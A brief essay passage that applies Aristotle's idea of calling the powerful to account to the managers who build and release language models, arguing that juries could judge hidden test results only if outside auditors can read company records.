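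Aristotle's remedy for powerful people was to call them to account, which works better on the people responsible for a machine than on the machine. The managers who chose a language model's aims and released it have property and reputations to lose, and the model has neither. A jury could judge whether those managers hid a test result or ignored a warning, even if the jurors didn't know how to build a model. But somebody would first have to go through the company's records, as auditors did with officials' records in Athens. If only the company's employees can read those records, or only its own model can explain them, the jury will hear only the company's side.
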